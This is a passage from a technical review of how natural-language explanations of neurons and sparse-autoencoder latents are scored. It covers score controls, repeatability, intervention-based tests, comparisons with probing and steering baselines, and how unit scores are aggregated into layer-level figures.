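TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of mark patterns on active and inactive passages. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no pattern in common. Suppose all inactive passages and 10% of active ones have four marks. For the number of marks, TV is 0.9, and the best counting rule scores 0.95. Copying the marks for inactive passages from randomly chosen active ones would reduce TV to 0 and leave counting rules at chance. Chen did not build such a test.

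EleutherAI's current code no longer centres the passages by default, which removes one clue to whether a passage is active, but it leaves another. It marks the 25th token in every inactive passage and in only 4.3% of active ones, so a rule that checks only whether that token is marked scores 0.978. The code also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen ten of the 50 test examples for each latent.

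A simulation can also score higher just by using information about which passages are active, which the order of the passages can reveal. OpenAI's data list each neuron's five top passages first. Predicting 1 on every token of those five and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations average 0.160. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so the result isn't evidence that it took a shortcut.

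One can separate knowledge of the passages from knowledge of the tokens by splitting the correlation:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat{s})}\;r_{\text{tokens}} + \sqrt{s\hat{s}}\;r_{\text{passages}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{s}$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_{\text{tokens}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's mean, and $r_{\text{passages}}$ is the correlation between the passage means. The second term can't exceed $\sqrt{s}$, which averages 0.288 for these neurons. Jev led GPT-4 by 0.037 on the same data, and 0.027 of that came from the second term, so its lead came mainly from better predicting which passages are active.

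### Shuffled explanations

A scorer may not use an available shortcut. For each of three language-model scorers, Chen found 16 stored items that the ninth-token rule gets wrong, and the scorers got nearly all of them right. It is less clear whether they use the number of marks. They did somewhat better on latents where the counting rule did better, but that could also be because some latents activate more sharply than others.

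The centred passages also don't seem to have much effect on which latents score best. Jev simulated 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on 64-token stretches of ordinary web text, where the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the web text, but the order of the latents stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A smaller distortion could have gone unnoticed, because when Chen tried the test on synthetic rankings, it reliably detected the cue only at weights of 0.7 or more.

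The web text also allowed a stricter control, in which each latent is scored again with another latent's explanation. Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019, so both scorers were using the explanations. Paulo and colleagues' random labels scored 0.51 on detection and fuzzing, which also suggests that scores depend on the explanations. The control takes only one extra scoring run, so it is hard to justify leaving it out.

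Controls are especially important for scorers trained on stored data. Chen trained a small model to predict latents' activity on Neuronpedia's passages from their explanations. The model scored 0.526 on new latents, but a copy trained without explanations still scored 0.438.

### An untrained subject model

Even a scorer that reads the label can give high scores to a dictionary for a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70M to 6.9B parameters, and on three randomized versions of each. The first version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. The third was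 the model before its first training step. The negative control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The SAEs used TopK with 32 active latents and an expansion factor of 64. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. For Pythia 6.9B, the researchers sampled every fourth layer. The scores of its trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the negative control's scores stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, and this gap was smaller in larger models.

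One likely reason is that a random transformer still gives each token its own vector. An SAE can find the direction for "because", and the label "the word 'because'" will then be accurate. The negative control removes exactly this regularity. To test how far latents depend on single tokens, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples. A latent that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight has about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the randomized ones it was generally lower and didn't rise.

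The labels for the random models may well be correct, so their high scores are not necessarily a scoring error. These scores show that labels can predict activity well even when there is no learned computation to explain. A team that wants to use its scores as evidence of learning could run the same pipeline on a randomized copy of its model and publish both results, along with the entropy.

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which fits the larger gap in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that concepts in language tend to be rare, and a random network can preserve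 that structure without having learned it, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

### A dictionary with random parts

Another control keeps the trained subject model and restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, where the latents' directions stay random and only the encoder trains
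- a frozen encoder, where the encoder's directions stay random and only the thresholds and the decoder train
- a soft-frozen decoder, where each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point

GPT-4o mini labeled 200 latents from each SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It then used each label to judge which of 100 passages activated the latent, as half of them did. With BatchTopK, average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

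The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for labels, because a label and its detection score depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A soft-frozen SAE has a fully trainable encoder, so it's not very surprising that its latents are easy to label. But 30% is a lot for latents whose encoder directions are random.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can combine 0.8 of its starting point with 0.6 of a perpendicular feature direction, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with typically about 0.02 between two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching a given feature direction exactly, but their calculation doesn't rule out substantial alignment.

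They also tried stricter limits. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the greatest possible alignment with a perpendicular feature from 0.6 to about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probe accuracy fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. Probe accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 as chance. The table gives both measures for BatchTopK at two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

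| SAE | Variance explained, layer 12 | Variance explained, layer 19 | Probe accuracy, layer 12 | Probe accuracy, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.887 | 0.721 | 0.806 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.659 | 0.758 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.555 | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.562 | 0.638 | 0.722 |

Over three training runs, the ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in 21 of 30 comparisons of probe accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the restricted SAEs match the ordinary ones is therefore somewhat too strong. The label scores come from a single run, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 has not been tested in this way. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs themselves.

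*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) partly answers the challenge by measuring what happens when latents are removed (ablation). A trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1, but beat a soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19. The paper attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. When the decoder was free to move, it ended far from its starting point, with a median similarity of 0.231. The measured advantage of a trained decoder depended on how strictly the baseline was frozen.

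Shuffled explanations can also serve as a control. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to examine predictions about clinical trials, tested latents on passages written to fit another latent's name. The latents passed this mismatched test only 2–4% of the time, while neurons and random directions passed 36–66% of the time because they are active on almost any text. Without this control, the neurons and random directions would have looked much better than they were.

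### Repeating the run

An average can be stable even if the individual scores aren't. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a latent keeps its score when someone repeats the procedure, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, a scorer rates how well passages fit the label, and the score measures whether the latent's strongest activations fall on the passages that fit. The experiments covered one layer each of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 latents at a time.

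To measure repeatability, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance comes from stable differences between latents, and the second from changes in one latent's score across repeats. An ICC of 1 means that every repeat gives the same scores, and 0 means that a latent's score in one run does not help predict its score in the next. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

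Suppose three latents are scored once, and then again in one of two ways:

| Latent | First run | Second run, stable | Second run, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Both versions of the second run have the same average, 0.63. With two runs, the usual estimate of the ICC is $(B - W)/(B + W)$, where $B$ is twice the variance of the latents' average scores and $W$ is the average variance within a latent. In the stable case, $B$ is 0.127 and $W$ is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.92. In the unstable case, $B$ is 0.022 and $W$ is 0.075, so the ICC is −0.55. The estimate can be negative, even though a ratio of variances can't, because it subtracts the noise, $W$, from $B$.

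Van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the pipeline at a time. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
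| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

The first row is the most worrying because the draws differ only by chance. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as random choices would, or less. A low ICC across corpora is less worrying, since a latent for computer code may behave differently on Wikipedia. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections of text.

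The ICC can be low even when the scores are precise. If all latents have nearly the same true score, even small errors will scramble their order. This might partly explain fuzzing's poor result when only the wording changed, though van der Ben and colleagues take that result as a sign that the scorer responds to wording instead of meaning.

The samples were also small. Each corpus supplied 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used. Requiring ten active examples would have excluded about half of the Apertus latents. Larger samples would probably give steadier scores, but the experiments used a single scorer, Gemini Flash, so they don't measure variation between scorers.

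SAE architecture affected scores less than pipeline choices did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect their pipelines more than their dictionaries.

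The choice of corpus can shift all the scores together. Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora. Sampling noise, however, should largely cancel in an average over many latents. The largest difference between two architectures on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, about five times the standard error expected with 250 latents from each. Within one fixed pipeline, an average can therefore distinguish two dictionaries even when the individual scores are too noisy to use.

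Judging individual labels requires repeated draws. If the errors are independent, averaging $k$ draws raises the ICC from $\rho$ to $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$. To reach an ICC of 0.75, detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. For simulation, the measured ICC is so close to zero that there may be no stable differences between labels for averaging to recover.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a less demanding check, which is to repeat the scoring with several draws and treat the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5. The overlap between the top latents should also be at least twice that expected by chance. They recommend reporting the corpus, the explainer, the number of draws and how the examples were chosen.

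### A bad latent or a bad explanation

If an explanation scores badly in every run, either it misses the latent's pattern or the latent has no clear pattern to explain. *DECODE* presents a visual tool for distinguishing these cases. Its case study covers 16,384 latents at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with explanations from three language models and three scores for each explanation.

The user first compares latents with similar directions. One latent was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but a neighbouring latent covered "state". Both had accurate labels, so scoring them separately would not have revealed the arbitrary boundary between them. The tool labels this incoherent splitting, a fault of the SAE.

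For the remaining latents, the user looks for a pattern in the active passages and checks whether the explanations describe it. If they do, the latent counts as well explained. If the passages share a word ending or a topic that the explanations omit, the problem is with the explainer. If the passages have nothing in common, the latent is noisy, and a better prompt won't help. A low fuzzing score with a high detection score suggests that the explanation identifies the right context but misses the tokens. It's best to read the passages before the explanations. One expert who read the explanations first later had to change three judgments, which the paper attributes to anchoring.

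Three experts each spent about two hours with the tool and made 138 to 168 judgments by hand. A classifier then extended these judgments to all the latents, placing 45–51% in the well-explained group and 43–47% in the noisy group. Taken at face value, these figures mean most failures come from the dictionary, so retraining the SAE would help more than improving the explainer.

These percentages depend heavily on the classifier, which did badly in a check on 233 latents that one of the paper's authors labelled with help from a language model. The experts' own judgments had a macro-F1 (the average F1 score over the five diagnostic categories) of 0.60–0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23–0.29. Combining the three experts' results gave 0.62, mostly because at least one expert had inspected each of the 233 latents by hand.

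Fixed thresholds on the scores, applied without human judgment, reached 0.36. They identified only 10% of the noisy latents and classified 58% of them as well explained.

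## Testing explanations on new text and by intervention

The scores and controls described so far use passages from a corpus and leave the subject model unchanged. A label that passes them may still fail on text outside the sample. It may also describe correctly when a unit is active but be wrong about what the unit does. And a unit with an accurate label may not be useful for any practical task. Each possibility needs its own test: text written to challenge the label, interventions that change the unit while the model runs, and comparisons with simpler methods on practical tasks.

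### Writing text to challenge a label

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a set of words and phrases and checked whether the neuron was active on everything in the set and on nothing else.

To measure each explanation's precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each one in a sentence. The neuron was active on 64% of them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for phrases on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. It covered 50%. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for randomly paired neurons and explanations. One neuron labeled "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta" but active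 in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

This is a strict test because any activation above zero counts, including weak ones that barely affect the simulation score. Some of the activations that the explanations missed may therefore be unimportant. But weak activations can't explain the low precision, because the neurons had no positive activation on over a third of the phrases they should have responded to.

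The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1 across the 300 neurons, all of which had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Within that range, a score of 0.95 is no better evidence of an accurate label than a score of 0.82. Simulation scores may still be informative across all neurons, because a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation.

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. The usual scoring set has five top passages and five random ones, so if a share $n$ of passages contain "2001", the probability that at least one random passage exposes the error is

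$$1 - (1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random passages include a counterexample is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. You would need 693 random passages for an even chance of finding one. The formula leaves out the top passages, which may also contain counterexamples. If 10% of passages that mention 2000 also mention 2001, the five top passages have a 41% chance of including one. The argument works best for counterexamples that rarely appear near the text that activates the unit.

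Written tests avoid this problem, but the writer has to decide what the label means. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, or all Italian food, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences, so their figures apply to the clearer part of each label's meaning.

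They also tested whether several neurons with similar labels represent a concept better than a single neuron does. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs, to recognize the concept from the neurons' activations. The table gives the probe's F1 score on neurons with matching labels and on random neurons from the same layer.

| Neurons read | Matching labels | Random neurons |
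|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by label adds only 0.04. Information about these concepts is spread widely across the layer, so a group of neurons can predict a concept well even if none of their labels mention it.

Written tests can also improve labels. Liu and colleagues revised SAE labels against new prompts and near misses, raising the score of labels based on corpus examples from 82.1% to 91.4%. These scores aren't comparable with the neurons' F1, partly because the method recomputes the activation threshold for each label. The method also keeps the best version from up to ten rounds, so the labels need a final score on fresh prompts, preferably from a different model.

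### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

A neuron may be active on years without the model using it to work with years. One way to find out is an interchange intervention, which gives a unit the value it has on a different prompt. Huang and colleagues describe the procedure with a simple task:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded value.
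3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model gives the expected answer. The model must solve the original task perfectly, because otherwise a failure could come from the model instead of the explanation.

Huang and colleagues applied this to numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's neuron explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by the score of the matching explanation and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based on how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with the relevant tokens.

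On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. Explanations about numbers did better than random, but much worse than the correlation ranking. Using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would therefore usually work no better than picking neurons at random.

The correlation ranking had an advantage because it used the tokens in the test prompts, but its success still shows that better choices of neurons were available. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behavior in the expected way.

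If swapping one neuron doesn't change the model's answer, that is only weak evidence against the neuron's label. If 100 neurons each carried 1% of the information about the year, swapping one would leave the answer at 2024 even if its label were correct. A label can also be too vague to use for choosing the right intervention. "Numerical values" could describe both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that compares two numbers, but changing them would affect different tasks.

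### Scoring a description of the effect

Some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output, such as the one that makes Gemma 2 9B write about reputation. Paulo and colleagues score such descriptions with an intervention score. For each prompt, the subject model generates one continuation with the latent's activity increased and one without the change. A scorer computes the log-probability of the description given each continuation. The score is the first log-probability minus the second, averaged over prompts. If increasing the latent's activity raises the probability of the description "words about reputation" from 0.001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

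Researchers have to control the size of the intervention, because a strong enough one makes the model repeat one word. That repetition is easy to describe but is little evidence of the latent's normal role. Paulo and colleagues adjust each intervention until it changes the next-token probabilities by a fixed KL divergence, to within about 10%. They score each description on 30 prompts the explainer hasn't seen, and generate at most eight tokens per prompt.

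At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the descriptions scored higher than those for a random SAE or the same descriptions shuffled among latents. Intervention scores were generally higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output. Fuzzing scores are for descriptions of a latent's input, while intervention scores are for descriptions of its effect on the output, so the slight negative correlation between them doesn't mean that a label with a good fuzzing score is wrong about the latent's effect. The correlation mostly disappeared in early layers and in layer 41.

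The reputation latent would count as unexplained if scored coverage were based on fuzzing alone. The percentage of latents that pass with each description should be published separately, because counting a latent as explained when either description passes would raise coverage without improving any label.

Liu and colleagues use a different output score. They increase a latent's activity, record which next tokens become more or less likely, and use a language model to identify which of those tokens the description covers. The score is the share of the total increase that falls on covered tokens, minus a penalty for covered tokens that the latent suppresses. Suppose a latent raises the logit (the model's raw score for a token) by 2 for "cute" and by 1 each for "lovely" and "fur", and lowers it by 1 for "fierce". The description "affectionate words" covers 3 of the 4 units of increase and scores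 0.75. "Adjectives" covers the same increases but also "fierce", so it scores 0.50.

Both the input and output descriptions passed for 215 of the 250 latents tested in Gemma 2 2B. For 63.7% of these 215, the two descriptions differed in meaning but were related, as with a latent that was active on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. For another 7%, the descriptions had no clear connection. One of these latents was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". For the rest, both descriptions expressed the same concept, as with a latent that was active on construction materials and promoted words like "mortar" and "limestone".

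Liu and colleagues also write a third description, which explains how the input and output are connected. Two human reviewers agreed with the automated pass-or-fail judgments of these descriptions for 95.0% and 92.5% of 40 sampled latents. This agreement shows only that people find the connections plausible. Almost anyone would accept a link between tourism and Malibu, for example, but the test doesn't check whether the model uses the latent to get from one to the other when nobody is increasing the latent's activity.

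### Predicting an intervention from activity

Intervening on millions of latents takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually choose a few whose activity correlates with the behavior they want to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such evidence generally can't determine the effect of an intervention.

In the simplest example, an activation has two entries that are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry correlates perfectly with the output, so a regression on it predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. But raising the first entry alone doesn't change the output. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this. Detection and fuzzing scores have the same limitation, because they also use only activity on existing text.

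With access to the model's weights, one can estimate the effect from gradients. Write $F(x)$ for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and $\Delta(x)$ for the change that the intervention makes to the activation $x$. For a small change, the average effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. They compared it with linear probes on one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When they set single latents to zero and the output changed, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probes.

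The probes did worse than a coin toss partly because they read only the last token of the prompt. They therefore predict no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens, and the comparison counts this as an error. Probes that read an average over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

Gradient estimates worked well for steering up to a latent's highest observed activation, but at five times that level they were badly wrong for most latents. They also apply only to the chosen output, so a latent with no effect on the answer "Paris" may still affect the tone of a letter.

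Gradients are a practical way to get some causal evidence about every latent in a dictionary. One backward pass gives the gradient at a layer for one prompt and one output, and multiplying that gradient by the decoder directions estimates each latent's effect on the output. A team could use these estimates to find latents that never seem to matter on a broad set of tasks, then check a sample of them with real interventions.

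### Probing and steering against simpler methods

One practical test of SAE latents is whether they do a job better than a method that doesn't need an SAE. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test on the task of detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with new jailbreaks. They expected a probe using only a few latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so to do better on the new prompts.

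A linear probe on the whole activation vector was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on prompts like the training prompts but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations. This suggests that some of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, where no label could describe it. The single latent may have failed because the SAE missed the concept, or because the model has no single feature for harmful intent and the linear probe was combining many features.

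*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from many datasets. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. They also warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness, so a dictionary with a lower FVU won't necessarily make better probes.

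The main comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, and tried to make Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

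Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive. They also did worse than other methods at detecting whether a text contained the concept. One of the best detection methods simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. The test texts included near misses that used the same word in another sense.

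AxBench tests the label together with the latent. A latent labelled "baseball" that promotes cricket fails, even if it does so very well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics, and matched latents to tags by F1. They adjusted F1 as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, which increases the penalty for false alarms. For a tag that 1% of posts have, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1.

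On several forums, the resulting latents steered about as well as AxBench's reference for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but less well than prompting. The selected latents steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so part of the improvement came from choosing better latents and part from better labels.

This is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels describe, but weak evidence about a typical latent. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 matches per forum, or about 0.04% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. The tags may also be easier concepts than AxBench's, since prompting improved as well.

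Their results seem to conflict with those of Guo and colleagues, because removing the one causal step from the selection method hardly changed how well the latents steered, but the two tests measure different things. A latent that is active on posts about baseball will often promote baseball words when someone raises its activation to several hundred, but this doesn't help predict how a small change affects the probability of one particular answer.

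Choosing latents by their output descriptions can also help. On 500 AxBench concepts at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Liu and colleagues had a language model read the input and output descriptions and judge which latents would steer well. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, this raised the steering score by 23.2% compared with using every latent. The score was also 30.5% higher than with an existing filter based on output effects alone, which implies that the existing filter did slightly worse than no filter. The score without filtering was only 0.14 out of 2, so even the improved selection steered badly on average.

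SAEs have helped in some cases. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in brackets, and corrected this before training the probes. The correction made the linear probes' task fairer and perhaps easier. They think they could have found the problem without SAEs given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can also find such patterns. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs gave the best available trade-off between stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text) and preserving its other abilities. Smith and colleagues consider most such successes somewhat niche, but still see promise in SAEs for auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about a dataset.

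### Why good labels and useful units come apart

A dictionary with accurate labels can still be a poor tool if it divides a concept differently than a task does. Suppose harmful requests fall into 20 equally common kinds, and each has its own latent with a perfect label. Each latent has 100% precision but only 5% recall, so none is a good detector of harmful requests. A linear probe can learn the whole category from labelled examples without anyone describing what its direction represents.

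The competing methods also have advantages unrelated to explanation. Probes are trained on examples of the exact concept, while an SAE is trained without information about which concepts will be tested. Prompting benefits from the model's training in following instructions. A prompt that produces a poem about baseball doesn't show which units the model used to write it, so a latent's label can still be correct even if prompting works better than intervening on that latent.

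Success on a task doesn't show that the labels are right. Twenty latents may detect harmful requests because of activity that their labels don't mention. To test the labels, a team could choose latents using only their labels, before seeing any task data, and compare them with latents chosen the same way after the labels have been shuffled. If both sets do equally well, the labels didn't help the team choose.

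## Turning unit scores into a figure for a layer or a model

Once every latent in a layer has a label and a score, people will want a single number for the layer and then one for the whole model. The same scores can give quite different numbers, depending on how much weight each latent gets and which latents the total includes.

### One layer, several figures

A hypothetical layer has a dictionary with 16,384 latents, an L0 of 50 and an FVU of 0.20. Every latent has a label, although some labels are based only on the latent's direction. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 384 latents are dead and another 1,000 are active too rarely to score. The other 15,000 get detection scores, and a label passes if it scores at least 0.75.

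| Latents (hypothetical) | Number | Mean score | Share of activations | Share of activation mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | 10,500 | 0.86 | 60% | 55% |
| Failing | 4,500 | 0.62 | 40% | 45% |
| Dead or too rare | 1,384 | – | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The fourth column counts how often the latents are active, and the last adds up how strongly. If $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$, $\tau$ the threshold and $w_i$ the latent's weight, the passing share is

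$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, $C$ is 70% of the scored latents or 64% of all latents. Weighting by frequency gives 60%, and by activation mass 55%. The mean score is 0.79, or 0.58 when rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect label gets 1.

These figures measure different things. A randomly chosen scored latent has a 70% chance of having a passing label. About 60% of the latents active on a typical token have passing labels. The 55% figure gives more weight to the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction.

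The rare latents barely affect the weighted figures. If each of the 1,000 is active at most 200 times, they account for at most 0.04% of the 500 million activations in the sample. A weighted figure can therefore look complete even if the labels are useless for the rare latents, which may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

Thresholds are also less reliable when tests are short. Suppose every label has a true accuracy of 0.72, so none should pass a threshold of 0.75. About half will still pass by luck on a test with 20 passages, and about 19% will on a test with 200. Scoring more latents doesn't correct the pass rate, but the mean score stays close to 0.72 at either test length.

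The rule for including latents can affect the overall figure more than the labels do. Zeng and colleagues found that 97.0% of the latents in a TopK dictionary were active at least once in their evaluation text, compared with 29.0% in a ReLU dictionary of the same size. If 70% of the active latents passed in each, scored coverage over all latents would be 68% for TopK and 20% for ReLU. The researchers also report that 2,916 of the TopK dictionary's 16,384 latents (18%) are "interpretable features". A latent qualifies if it has an activation above 15 and at least four active contexts, so the 18% measures activity and doesn't depend on whether anyone can explain the latent.

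### Whether the most active latents have worse labels

In the hypothetical layer, weighting by activation mass lowers the passing share because the more active latents have worse labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. It calculated each latent's share of the total activation on each input, averaged this over inputs, and sorted the latents into four groups. It then scored the labels with its three-passage ranking test, on which random guessing would score 17%.

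The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1), but it reversed slightly for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, possibly because those had a high L0. The gap persisted when the study compared latents that were active equally often, and when it swapped explainers and judges on six SAEs. Another test used 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts and needed no language-model judge. It also found that dominant latents were less likely to stay within one concept.

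The study concludes that some dictionaries appear to have one meaning per latent, although their most influential latents still mix several. The direction of the effect seems fairly well established for most architectures, but the average gap is only 2.3 points, which gives little reason to expect a drop as large as the 15 points in the hypothetical layer.

A few latents can still matter a lot. The ten that are active most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and over 30% in some dictionaries. Delisle and Tan separately scored the 100 most important latents in each of eight models. In an ordinary dictionary for Pythia 1.4B, these latents' labels had an average AUROC of 0.551, barely above chance, when a Qwen model wrote them and a Mistral model scored them. Swapping the two models raised the average to 0.669. Training the dictionary without the dominant direction,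 PC1, raised the two results to 0.732 and 0.743, though it lowered the scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. An average over a random sample of latents would have missed most of this, because 100 latents are a small part of a dictionary.

### Why the figures can't be multiplied

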